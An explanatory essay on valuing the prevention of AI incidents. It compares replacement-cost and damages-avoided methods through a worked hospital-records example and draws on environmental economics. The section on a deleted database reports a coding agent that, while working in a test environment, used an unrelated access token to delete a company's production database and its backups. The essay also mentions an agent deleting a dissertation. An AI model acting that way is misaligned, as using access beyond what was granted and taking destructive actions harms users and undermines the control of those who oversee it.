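# Valuing the prevention of AI incidents when losses may be catastrophic or irreversible

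## What does it mean to put a value on an AI incident that did not happen?

To stop AI systems from causing harm, companies and governments spend money on limiting what software agents may do, keeping backups, testing models before release and hiring outside evaluators. Cost-benefit analysis, the usual way of judging such spending, requires an estimate of the benefit. An analyst can count the people who cross a bridge, but when prevention succeeds, the harm doesn't occur, so the analyst has to work from a loss that nobody observes. Many years without an incident would also have happened without the spending. If an incident has a 5% chance of happening each year, about 95 years in 100 would pass without one even if there were no safeguards.

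Economists who study floods, pollution and road deaths have put values on prevented harm for decades, and most of the tools for AI come from them. Work on AI policy has started to use the same accounting. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats the net benefit of AI as its gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. But these costs range from a corrupted database to the death of very many people, and adding them together assumes that money, repair or some other good can substitute for whatever would be lost. That assumption is safe for a server, but much less obviously safe for a population or a political system.

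An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies), list the harms that count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Their definition covers deliberate misuse, malfunction, and problems that arise when several AI systems interact. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. If an agent tries to delete a database and fails for lack of permission, it may harm nobody, but an analyst can still use the attempt to help estimate how likely a deletion is.

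### The benefit formula

The expected loss from an incident is its probability multiplied by its size. The benefit of a preventive measure is the difference between two expected losses:

**benefit = (probability without the measure × loss without it) − (probability with it × loss with it)**

A measure can reduce the probability of an incident, the loss it would cause, or both. A rule that stops an agent from running delete commands lowers the probability, while a backup reduces only the loss. A measure that halves both cuts the expected loss by three quarters. When an incident could cause losses of different sizes, the analyst multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results to get the expected loss, once without the measure and once with it. The net benefit is the difference between the two totals minus the cost of the measure.

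It is easy to overstate the value of a preventive measure. A vendor who claims that a filter "saved" a customer $40 million, because an incident costs that much, has left out the probability of an incident without the filter and the probability with it.

The first bracket in the formula is the baseline, meaning what would happen, and with what probability, if nobody took the measure. This can differ from what happened last year. The distinction matters in American law on oil spills and chemical releases. The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on how to assess such damage, defines the baseline as the condition a natural resource would be in today had the release not occurred, which may differ from its condition the day before the release. For an AI example, suppose a cloud provider is about to switch on deletion protection for all its customers. A firm that buys its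 own protection will then gain less from it than last year's incidents suggest. If the firm is also about to give its agents wider access to its systems, last year's incidents may understate the gain.

Someone assessing the damage from a spill compares the actual world with one where the spill didn't happen, whereas someone deciding on prevention compares a world with the preventive measure to one without it. The incident might not happen in either of those worlds.

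### Putting losses into money

The formula requires losses to be measured in a common unit, and economists use money. The National Research Council's *Valuing Ecosystem Services* (2005) explains that the value of a change is the amount that would have to be added to or subtracted from people's income to leave them equally satisfied with or without the change. Willingness to pay is the most people would give up to obtain an improvement or to avoid a loss or a risk. Willingness to accept is the least they would take as compensation for the loss.

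Whether to measure willingness to pay or willingness to accept depends on who has a right to what. If a factory contaminates a lake that the public had a right to enjoy clean, the proper measure is the compensation that would restore people's earlier level of satisfaction. By the same reasoning, patients who have a right to intact medical records should be asked what they would accept for losing them. The National Research Council reports that economists have had trouble measuring willingness to accept, and that most applied work relies on willingness to pay. The choice probably matters little for things with close substitutes. For things without any, the gap between the two measures can be huge, because people cannot pay more than they have but can refuse any sum.

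Prevention also has to be valued beforehand, while the outcome is still uncertain. Economists call the amount people would pay at that stage the option price, and it can apply to a change in probability alone, such as a lower chance that a beach erodes. The option price can differ from the reduction in expected loss. Under the benefit formula, a 1% chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million, but people who buy insurance routinely pay more than their expected loss to remove a risk. The formula is a good approximation when a loss is small relative to the resources of those who bear it, but it may be a poor one when the loss could ruin them.

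Many losses would occur years from now, so analysts discount them, converting each future sum into the amount they consider equivalent today. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a loss of $1 billion fifty years from now counts as about $34 million today, compared with about $228 million at 3% and $372 million at 2%.

Those three rates come from a live dispute in American policy over Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on analysing regulations. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says the 2003 version told agencies to use both 7% and 3%, while the 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a long-term rate of 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the later part of the next century. In the 2025 executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, President Trump told the budget office to bring back the 2003 version, and the office did so that February, according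 to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The reversal raised the discount rates in the guidance without any new evidence about the harms. This hardly matters for an incident that might happen next year, but it could decide whether a measure is justified when its benefits are two generations away.

### What "$10 million per life" means

Deaths enter the calculation through the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, that reduction means one fewer death on average, for which the group would pay a total of $10 million (100,000 × $100).

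Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, says the federal government generally values a statistical life at a round $10 million. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, after yearly adjustments for prices and real incomes.

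Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* describes how people commonly mistake the figure for the worth of a named individual. Nobody in the EPA's example has put a price on a person or agreed to die for $10 million. Nor does the figure measure what a family or a government would pay to rescue someone facing certain death. Partly to avoid this confusion, the EPA has proposed quoting the value per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A value of $10 million per statistical life is equivalent to $10 per micro-risk.

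The figure also applies only to a certain size of risk. The EPA's (2024) guidelines for economic analysis describe environmental policies as making marginal changes in risks that are already relatively small, and the agency's guidance page gives reductions of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year as typical. At $10 million per statistical life, a reduction of 1 in 1,000 is worth $10,000 to the person concerned, which is a lot but conceivable to pay. At the same rate, removing a 1 in 10 chance of death would be worth $1 million, more than most people could raise. Somewhere between those two risks, the rate stops describing what anyone would pay, and whether it applies to human extinction is a further question.

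### Two ways to estimate the loss

Environmental economists developed two methods for valuing losses that have no market price, such as flood damage and lost wetlands, and both carry over to AI incidents. The replacement cost method values a loss at the cost of restoring what an incident destroys or providing an equivalent. The damages avoided method values a preventive measure by how much it reduces expected losses relative to the baseline.

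A wetland that stores floodwater and filters drinking water can be valued by replacement cost or by damages avoided. Replacement cost is the price of a reservoir and filtration plant that could do the same work. IW:LEARN, a network for sharing experience of water projects, similarly lists seawalls as the replacement for coastal dunes. To value the damages avoided, the analyst estimates how much more flooding and illness people would suffer without the wetland, and what that would cost them. Much of the appeal of replacement cost is that a construction firm can quote for a reservoir, whereas the analyst has to model the extra flooding. But the UN regional commission ESCAP attaches conditions to the method, including that society would actually replace what it had lost.

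Both methods are easier to apply after the event, but by then it is often too late. The National Research Council gives the example of coastal marshes where fish breed. People may notice what the marshes were worth only when the catch declines, and by then repair may be difficult or impossible. Similarly, staff who hand their work to an AI system could lose their skills, and their employer may not put a value on those skills until the system fails.

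### Catastrophic, unbounded and irreversible losses

Discussions of AI risk often conflate these three terms, as do some official definitions. Perset and Aranda, for example, count an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure as "serious" only if the disruption is also irreversible, although a national power cut can do enormous harm and be over in a week. The three properties cause different problems for valuation, and a loss can have any one of them without the others.

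A catastrophic loss is large enough to change the income, population or institutions of a whole society. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that failures of advanced AI models could disrupt essential services and infrastructure on a wide scale. Imagine that such a failure stops a country's payment systems for a month. National income drops sharply, then engineers restart the systems and trade recovers. The loss is catastrophic, but the country can repair the systems, and a month's economic activity gives a rough ceiling on the damage. (The OECD paper's own top category, the "AI disaster", is wider. It includes events that overwhelm a single community, so the failure of one town's only hospital could qualify.)

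A loss is unbounded when there is no limit to how large it could be. The term describes the possibilities before an incident, since every incident that has ended has a finite cost. Suppose an AI agent releases a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Most such outbreaks might stop after a few machines, and technicians could clean up each of them. But an insurer could not tell from past outbreaks how far the worst one would spread. The number of computers in the world does limit the loss, but that limit is so far above ordinary losses that an analyst may do better to model the loss as unbounded.

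An irreversible loss is one that nobody can undo at any cost within the period that matters. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and one patient dies, the death is irreversible, but the country's income, population and institutions carry on as before, and the extent of the loss is clear.

A loss can also be both catastrophic and irreversible. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whom Gilson interviewed, gives the example of an AI-engineered virus that could kill everyone. The number of deaths could not exceed the number of people alive, but the value of what was lost might have no upper limit.

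Lock-in is a separate case, in which a state persists because leaving it has become very difficult or impossible. For example, a government might move its whole benefits system onto one supplier's AI and let go the officials who knew how to run it by hand. Nothing has broken, and there may never have been an event that anyone would report as an incident. The harm, if any, is that the government can no longer choose some alternatives. Some lock-in can be reversed, unlike strictly irreversible loss. The government could rebuild its old capacity by spending ten years and a great deal of money.

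### An example: a hospital network's records

An invented case lets readers compare the methods on the same facts. A hospital network uses an AI agent to maintain its computer systems, and the agent might delete patient records. The network can buy a safeguard that makes a deletion less likely but does not change the harm it would cause.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Annual probability of deletion without the safeguard | 4% |
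| Annual probability of deletion with the safeguard | 1% |
| Cost of the safeguard | $1 million a year |
| Cost of restoring the records | $20 million |
| Interim losses | $30 million |
| Lasting damage if nothing is restored | $200 million |

Interim losses are the harm that people suffer between the incident and full restoration: cancelled operations, repeated tests, and staff working from paper. Lasting damage is the harm that follows if the records are never recovered, for instance because doctors treat patients without knowing their histories. The dollar figures cover losses to patients as well as to the network. This matters because the network pays for the safeguard while patients would bear much of the harm, and a policy can pass a cost-benefit test even when the people who gain are not the people who pay. By the standards above, the loss is bounded and well short of catastrophic.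 It is irreversible if nobody can reconstruct the records.

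## When does the cost of replacing what was lost measure the benefit of prevention?

The hospital network would have to spend $20 million to restore its records, and under the replacement cost method, that sum is the size of the loss. The cost of a repair isn't obviously the same as the harm from the damage. The argument for treating them as equal depends on what people can do after they lose something.

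Suppose a firm loses a file and can immediately buy a perfect copy for $5,000. However much the file matters to the firm, the loss can't exceed $5,000, because the firm can buy the copy and be back where it started. If the file is worth only $1,000 to the firm, it will do without and lose $1,000. The loss is therefore the lower of the replacement price and the value of the thing to the people who had it. An analyst who knows only the price knows the most the loss could be, and even that limit holds only if the replacement is as good as the original and arrives immediately.

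### From water planning to wetlands

Economists who planned water systems had rules for using the replacement cost method by 1971, when Charles Howe published a book on the subject. The method became controversial when other researchers applied it to marshes. *The Value of the Tidal Marsh* (Gosselink, Odum and Pope, 1974) valued the breakdown of waste by marshes at the cost of tertiary treatment plants, which carry out an advanced and expensive stage of cleaning sewage. *Valuing the Environment as Input* (Ellis and Fisher, 1986) reports the result as $2,500 per acre per year.

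Two agricultural economists at Virginia Tech, Leonard Shabman and Sandra Batie, criticised the marsh study in *Estimating The Economic Value Of Natural Coastal Wetlands* (1977) and again in a 1978 article. Shabman and Batie (1979), in *Estimating the Economic Value of Coastal Wetlands*, then listed three conditions for using the method properly:

- The alternative provides the same service as the thing it replaces.
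- It is the cheapest way of providing that service.
- There is substantial evidence that society would demand the service at a price equal to the cost of the cheapest alternative.

The National Research Council credits these conditions to the 1978 article, though Shabman and Batie themselves cite Howe's book. The Council words the last condition more loosely, requiring evidence that society would demand the service "if it were provided by that least-cost alternative". I would keep the price in that condition, because almost anyone would accept a rebuilt archive if it were free.

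Even when an estimate meets all three conditions, the Council treats it as a last-resort "proxy", because it measures what a service costs to provide, not what people would give up to have it. The Council's example of an appropriate use is New York City's water supply, much of which is purified by the Catskills watershed. The city decided to restore the watershed after comparing the cost with that of a new filtration system. Because the city had to supply clean water, it would have paid for the filtration system if it had not restored the watershed.

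### How the estimate goes wrong

Shabman and Batie show that replacement cost overstates a loss when nobody would buy the replacement. Suppose an acre of wetland produces a ton of marine worms a year, and a laboratory could breed a ton of worms for $100,000. The wetland's worms are worth $100,000 only if society would pay that much for them. If people would pay only $50, they lose $50 of value when the worms are lost, and the replacement cost is 2,000 times the loss.

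Usually people would pay to replace some of what was lost but not all of it, so the cost of full replacement is more than their loss. Ellis and Fisher analyse this case with supply and demand curves, and an invented example gives the same result. Suppose a marsh cleans 100 units of water for free, and a treatment plant could do it for $10 a unit. People would pay at least $10 for each of the first 60 units, but an average of only $4 for each of the other 40. If the marsh disappears, they buy 60 units from the plant for $600 and go without the rest, losing another $160 in benefits. Their total loss is $760, compared with the $1,000 it would cost to replace everything.

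The estimate is also too high if it uses the price of an unnecessarily expensive replacement. Ellis and Fisher cite evidence that limiting fertiliser runoff from farms may keep an estuary clean for less than a treatment plant would. If such limits kept the water as clean for $500 an acre, the marsh's cleaning service would be worth at most $500 an acre, and the $2,500 figure would be at least five times the service's true value.

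When the replacement provides a different service from what was lost, its cost can overstate or understate the benefit of prevention. Shabman and Batie compared stretches of the Chesapeake Bay shoreline and found that wetlands eroded as fast as dry land under similar winds and tides. Valuing those wetlands at the price of a seawall would have credited them with protection they didn't provide. Health economists sometimes value an illness at the cost of treating it, which can be too low. The National Research Council points out that a patient whose treatment is only partly successful might pay more than that to avoid the illness. For example, if someone spends $8,000 treating an infection and still loses some hearing, the infection did more than $8,000 of harm.

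### Repairs, substitutes and safeguards

Only after an incident does an organisation pay to restore a database, which gets the same records back, or to buy a substitute that does the same job, such as temporary staff who phone patients and write down their medical histories again.

Protection costs differ from replacement costs because an organisation pays for safeguards such as off-site backups every year, whether or not anyone deletes anything. This spending belongs on the cost side of the calculation. If an analyst counted the price of a safeguard as its benefit, every safeguard would appear to break even, even one that prevented no losses.

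What people spend on protection is some evidence of how much they value it. The National Research Council describes households that buy bottled water because their supply is contaminated. A household that voluntarily spends $300 a year this way presumably values avoiding the contaminated water at $300 a year or more. By the same reasoning, a firm's spending on backups suggests a minimum for what it thinks the protection is worth. But that minimum reflects only the value to the firm, which may have given little thought to its customers' losses.

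Insurance changes who bears a loss, but it doesn't prevent the loss or replace what was lost. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, distinguish premiums, which transfer a loss, from controls such as human review, which can stop an agent before it does something irreversible. If an insurer paid the hospital network $20 million, the network could pay for the restoration, but the insurer would be $20 million poorer, so society's total loss would be the same.

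### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), by the company's founder, describes the deletion. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, in nine seconds. The volume also held the routine backups, and the latest copy that PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

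The deletion happened on a Friday, and on Saturday people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He expected sorting out newer customers' billing accounts to take weeks.

Railway then recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. The company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), says the customer got all its data back. Railway now lets customers undo any deletion for 48 hours.

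On Saturday, the easiest way anyone at PocketOS knew of to replace the database would have taken weeks of manual work and still left gaps. By Sunday, replacing it took half an hour of Railway's time. The database was just as important, but the estimated cost of replacing it had fallen sharply because a backup had been found. An analyst who used Sunday's figure would conclude that preventing the deletion was worth almost nothing, even though the disruption had lasted about 30 hours and rental firms had spent Saturday doing emergency paperwork. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for such knock-on losses, which leaves users to bear them.

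It's also easy to count the cost of replacing something that was recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the harms. Anyone who relied on that entry might include the cost of recreating three months of bookings, which Railway had in fact recovered.

If no backup survives, the replacement may differ from the original. Crane mentions another Cursor user, who asked for help finding duplicate articles and watched the agent delete a dissertation. Without a copy, the closest replacement would be to write the dissertation again. An analyst could price the months of work, but the new text would be different and the student would graduate later.

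### Leaks, stolen models, corrupted software and lost skills

When an AI system leaks personal data, people lose secrecy, and money can restore only some of it. A bank can cheaply replace a leaked card number with one that works just as well, but nobody can give a patient a new medical history. A company might pay for a service that watches for identity fraud, but this replaces only part of what the patient lost, so its price may understate the harm. The price could also overstate what the monitoring is worth, if patients wouldn't have bought it with their own money. A law requiring the company to provide the monitoring wouldn't show that it was worth the price, because the company would be paying to comply with the law.

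The cost of training a model, say $100 million, is also a poor measure of the loss when the model's weights are stolen. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The developer still has its own copy and does not need to train the model again, but it has lost exclusive use of the model and control over who uses it. Spending $100 million on a better model might restore the developer's commercial lead and so make up for part of the loss, but it would not help the victims if the thief used the old model to attack hospitals.

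The main danger in valuing a corrupted software supply chain is pricing the wrong replacement. Suppose an agent inserts malicious code into a software package that 10,000 firms build into their own products. The publisher can restore the last clean version for perhaps $2,000. But each firm has to find out whether the code ran on its machines and rebuild those where it did. At an average of $5,000 per firm, that comes to $50 million. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which can start small and spread quickly, and the publisher's cost covers only the damage at the source. The $50 million still excludes losses from any passwords the malicious code copied before the firms removed it. But the rebuilding cost overstates the loss for firms that would retire an old machine rather than pay to rebuild it.

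Lost staff skills are even harder to price. An insurer's claims handlers might rely on an AI system for so long that they can no longer assess claims without it. The insurer could retrain all 500 of them, but it may not want to if they would use the skill only when the system fails. A team of 40 who stay in practice might be enough to handle urgent claims during an outage. If the insurer and its customers could tolerate delays to the other claims, the cost of that team would be a better estimate of the benefit of prevention than the cost of retraining everyone.

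The estimate for one insurer also can't simply be multiplied across the industry. One insurer can hire experienced handlers from its competitors, but if every insurer has let the skill lapse, there may be nobody to hire and few people left who could teach it. Shabman and Batie similarly argue that losing one unproductive acre of wetland where thousands remain probably matters less than losing a productive acre where few are left.

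### The hospital's safeguard

The hospital network's records nearly meet the conditions. Assume $20 million is the lowest price at which anyone could restore them. Paying it is clearly worthwhile for society, because the lasting damage without restoration would be $200 million. A network that considered only its own finances might still refuse.

The safeguard reduces the annual probability of deletion from 4% to 1%, so the replacement cost method gives a benefit of:

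**(4% − 1%) × $20 million = $0.6 million a year**

The safeguard costs $1 million a year, $0.4 million more than its estimated benefit to the network. An analyst using this estimate would reject it.

But the restored records can replace the originals only once they arrive, and the calculation leaves out the $30 million in losses that build up before then. It also assumes that the records can be restored for $20 million. If the agent deleted the backups too, as the PocketOS agent appeared to have done, restoration might be impossible at any price.

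Leaving out the interim losses can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a contractor offers to restore the records in a day for $25 million, rather than in several weeks for $20 million. The network would be wise to accept, because the extra $5 million would prevent most of the $30 million in interim losses. A deletion would then do much less harm overall, so preventing one should be worth less. But an analyst who counted only the restoration bill would raise the estimated benefit of the safeguard from $0.6 million to $0.75 million a year.

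## How are damages avoided calculated, and why can they reverse the decision?

To value the hospital's safeguard by damages avoided, an analyst adds up everything people would lose if the agent deleted the records. Patients and staff suffer the interim losses in any case. After that, the network can either pay to restore the records or leave them lost and live with the lasting damage. If it picks whichever costs society less, then:

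**loss = interim loss + the smaller of replacement cost and lasting damage**

Restoring the records costs $20 million and losing them for good would do $200 million of damage, so the network restores them. The loss is $30 million + $20 million = $50 million, and the benefit of the safeguard is:

**(4% − 1%) × $50 million = $1.5 million a year**

The safeguard costs $1 million a year, so it passes the cost-benefit test. It failed when the analyst used replacement cost, which put the benefit at $0.6 million. Interim losses account for the entire difference.

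Now suppose the agent destroys the backups too, and nobody can reconstruct the records at any price, so there is no replacement cost to use. The loss is then $30 million + $200 million = $230 million, and the safeguard is worth 3% of that, or $6.9 million a year. An analyst who still used the old $20 million quote would understate the loss by a factor of more than 11.

The two methods agree when there is no interim loss and replacement costs no more than the lasting damage. When replacement costs much more than the damage, using replacement cost overstates the benefit of prevention instead of understating it. Suppose the agent looks after an archive of old X-ray films, which would also cost $20 million to recreate. Losing them would cause $1 million of interim losses and $3 million of lasting damage. The films would not be worth recreating, so the loss is $4 million, and cutting its probability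 by three percentage points is worth $120,000 a year. Using replacement cost would put the benefit at $600,000. A safeguard costing $300,000 a year would then appear worthwhile, even though it costs more than twice what it saves.

The formula treats the interim loss as fixed, but a faster repair would reduce it. If the contractor who offered to restore the records in a day for $25 million could cut the interim losses to $2 million, the total cost of a deletion would be $27 million. The safeguard would then be worth $0.81 million a year, which is again less than it costs. So whether the network should buy the safeguard depends on how quickly the network could recover without it.

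### Building the estimate

The hospital's probabilities and losses are invented. For a real system, the analyst must first list what could go wrong. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, sorted possible attacks by attacker, target and method. They then dropped combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical, or in which they expected AI to help little. That left nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

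Test scores can't replace such a list. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a model's capabilities are a source of risk and that scores measuring them are an input to a risk estimate. A test might show that a model can find flaws in software, but the analyst still needs to know how many people would use it for attacks and how much damage they would do.

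Analysts also tend to list things that have already happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never occurred, while insurance underwriters working independently estimate their probabilities and losses. A federal terrorism insurance programme in the US has already done something similar, asking insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The exercise makes the list longer, though nobody can tell how much is still missing. Any scenario left off the list counts as zero, which distorts the estimated benefit of a measure only if the measure would have changed that scenario's probability or losses.

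Next, the analyst gives each scenario a baseline probability and lists its losses from repair, interruption, injury, and effects on third parties. Suppose the hospital's $30 million of interim losses consists of $12 million from delayed treatment, $8 million from repeated tests, $6 million from extra staff time, and $4 million from harm to patients who get the wrong treatment while their records are missing. If the network compensates those patients, the analyst shouldn't add the payment, because it only changes who bears the loss, as an insurance payout does.

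The analyst then estimates each probability and loss again with the measure in place, and adds up the differences. Any harm the measure itself causes, such as blocking legitimate work, counts as a cost.

If the network pays for the safeguard once and benefits for years, the analyst also has to discount the future benefits. Suppose a five-year licence costs $6.5 million and prevents an expected $1.5 million of losses at the end of each year. The benefits are worth $6.9 million today at a discount rate of 3%, but only $6.2 million at 7%, so the licence is worth buying only at the lower rate.

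Double counting is easiest to miss when an organisation is considering several measures. Without a safeguard or usable backups, the hospital network's expected loss is 4% × $230 million = $9.2 million a year. The safeguard alone would save $6.9 million. Backups that the agent can't reach would alone save $7.2 million, by reducing the loss from an incident from $230 million to $50 million. Adding the two savings gives $14.1 million, which is more than the original expected loss. With both measures in place, the expected loss is 1% × $50 million = $0.5 million, so together they save $8.7 million. Once the network has the backups, the safeguard adds only $1.5 million.

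Scenarios can also overlap. "The agent deletes the records" and "a criminal tricks the agent into deleting the records" are partly the same event, so an analyst who gives each its full probability counts some deletions twice. Murray and colleagues had the same problem with the steps in an attack, and sometimes left out "defence evasion" as a separate step because the probabilities of the other steps already reflected whether the attacker would be caught.

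### The loss exceedance curve

Very different risks can have the same expected loss. Analysts show the difference with a loss exceedance curve, which plots the probability that losses in a year will exceed each amount.

Suppose that one in eight of the hospital's deletions also destroys the backups. Without the safeguard, the network then has a 3.5% chance each year of losing $50 million and a 0.5% chance of losing $230 million. If the safeguard cuts both probabilities by three quarters, three points on the two curves are:

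| Size of loss | Probability of a larger loss, without the safeguard | Probability of a larger loss, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4% | 1% |
| $100 million | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| $250 million | 0% | 0% |

The area under each curve is the expected annual loss, because each dollar of loss is weighted by the probability that losses reach it. Without the safeguard, the network has a 4% chance of losing the first $50 million, which contributes $2 million, and a 0.5% chance of losing the next $180 million, which contributes $0.9 million, for a total of $2.9 million. With the safeguard, the expected loss is about $0.7 million. The benefit is the area between the curves, about $2.2 million a year.

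The curves also show which losses a measure prevents. Analysts often estimate damages avoided by multiplying the number of incidents prevented by the average loss per incident. This works if the measure prevents small and large incidents in equal proportion. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year that cost $10,000 each, and one incident a decade that costs $50 million. Its expected loss is $6 million a year, of which $5 million comes from the rare incident. A filter that stops 90 of the 100 small incidents saves $0.9 million a year, or 15% of the expected loss. Multiplying 90 by the average loss of about $60,000 would give $5.4 million.

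Analysts usually have the least data about the right-hand end of the curve, and if the curve falls slowly enough there, the area under it is infinite.

### Where the probabilities come from

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of many houses. AI systems change too fast to leave such records, so recent models build their estimates from smaller parts. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For example, if 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

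The probability of success is also a product. The modellers split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving between its machines, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. An attack fails if any step fails. Because the steps are related, experts estimate the chance of each one assuming the attacker has managed the one before. If three steps are independent and each works half the time, one attack in eight succeeds. But if attackers who manage the first step always manage the other two, half of all attacks succeed.

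The modellers first used case studies and threat reports to fill in these numbers for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular problems from two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed the answers with the others, and revised them. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplied the values, which produced a distribution of annual losses.

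A developer deciding whether to add a filter to its model needs to know the losses with the model but without the filter. Murray and colleagues use "baseline" to mean the world without AI, which is the wrong comparison for valuing a safeguard. A filter against misuse could prevent at most the extra losses that AI causes, and it would prevent less if attackers could switch to another company's model.

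The nine experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which had ten factors and required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the factors were multiplied together, the human estimates of how much AI raised total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The hospital's safeguard passes by a margin of only 50%, so a tenfold uncertainty about the loss would make its estimated benefit useless.

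The upper end of a range can matter more than the best guess. For quantities, the modellers use a distribution whose average is (lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) ÷ 6. If the damage from an attack is most likely to be $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $21 million, the average is $5 million. If the highest value is $3 million instead, the average falls to $2 million, even though the most likely value is the same. This helps explain why, in two scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this result partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those in the original estimates, and partly to the experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

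Critics of this approach think asking experts directly for the total annual damage would be more informative, because multiplying ten guesses also multiplies their errors. If every factor is 1.5 times too high, the total is almost 58 times too high. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, and the total would typically be wrong by a factor of three or four.

I think the stronger objection is that the factors affect one another. When a type of attack pays well, more criminals take it up. Firms that are losing money to attackers spend more on defence, and attackers may run out of easy targets. Experts can allow for these effects when they estimate the total, but not when they are asked about a single step. They might even agree about every step and still reject the total because they disagree with how the modellers combined the steps. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts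 to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

Defenders of the approach reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Two experts who give different totals may have been imagining different attacks. A breakdown also shows which factors drive the risk, and Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. The defenders concede that recombining the answers could cancel out any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions.

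The benefit of a preventive measure is the difference between total losses with and without it, so estimating one total isn't enough. An expert who thinks attacks cost $500 million a year may have no idea whether a new login check would reduce that to $485 million or $450 million. Estimating how many break-ins the check would stop is easier. But the value of stopping them still depends on getting the total roughly right, so it makes sense to ask experts for both estimates, and to find out why if the two disagree badly.

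### Mangroves and breakwaters

Barbier (2007) used both methods to value the same benefit, the storm protection that mangroves give the land behind them, in *Valuing ecosystem services as productive inputs*. Mangroves are trees that grow along tropical shores. By some estimates, Thailand lost more than half of its mangrove forest between 1961 and 1996, mainly to shrimp farms and other coastal development.

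A breakwater could replace the storm protection that mangroves provide, at $1,011 per metre of coast in 1996 prices. Barbier assumed that it would protect the coast as well as a strip of mangroves 75 metres wide, which puts the replacement cost at about $14,000 per hectare a year. By one estimate, Thailand was losing 18 square kilometres of mangroves a year. Valued at replacement cost, the lost storm protection was worth $25.5 million a year.

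To estimate the damages, Barbier compared the number of destructive coastal disasters in each of 21 provinces from 1979 to 1996 with the area of mangroves there. The model controlled for population density, a trend over time and differences between stretches of coast. Losing one square kilometre of mangroves was associated with a 0.36% rise in the expected number of disasters. Barbier multiplied the extra disasters by the average damage to get a loss of $3.4 million a year for the same 18 square kilometres, with a 95% confidence interval from $2.3 million to $5.8 million. The replacement cost estimate was more than seven times as high.

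Most of the gap comes from assuming that people would build the breakwaters. A breakwater costs the same however often storms come, while the damages avoided depend on how often they come and what they destroy. Barbier also doubts that replacing all the lost mangroves with barriers would be the cheapest way to protect the coast. In the formula, replacement cost is higher than the lasting damage, so the damage is the right figure. Barbier (2015), in *Valuing the storm protection service of estuarine and coastal ecosystems*, calls replacement cost a "second-best" method for this purpose.

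The $3.4 million estimate is uncertain. Barbier's text gives an average damage of $190 million per disaster for 1979–96, which would make the annual loss about $10.5 million. The published $3.4 million matches an average of $61 million, the figure for 1996–2004. Using the higher average would shrink the gap between the methods to about two and a half times. But the model counts disasters by province, so if a storm that hit three provinces was counted three times, multiplying by the damage from the whole storm would overstate the loss. The damage figures leave out the value of lives lost. Provinces that cleared their mangroves may also have put up more buildings near the shore, which would make storms more destructive even if the mangroves gave no protection.

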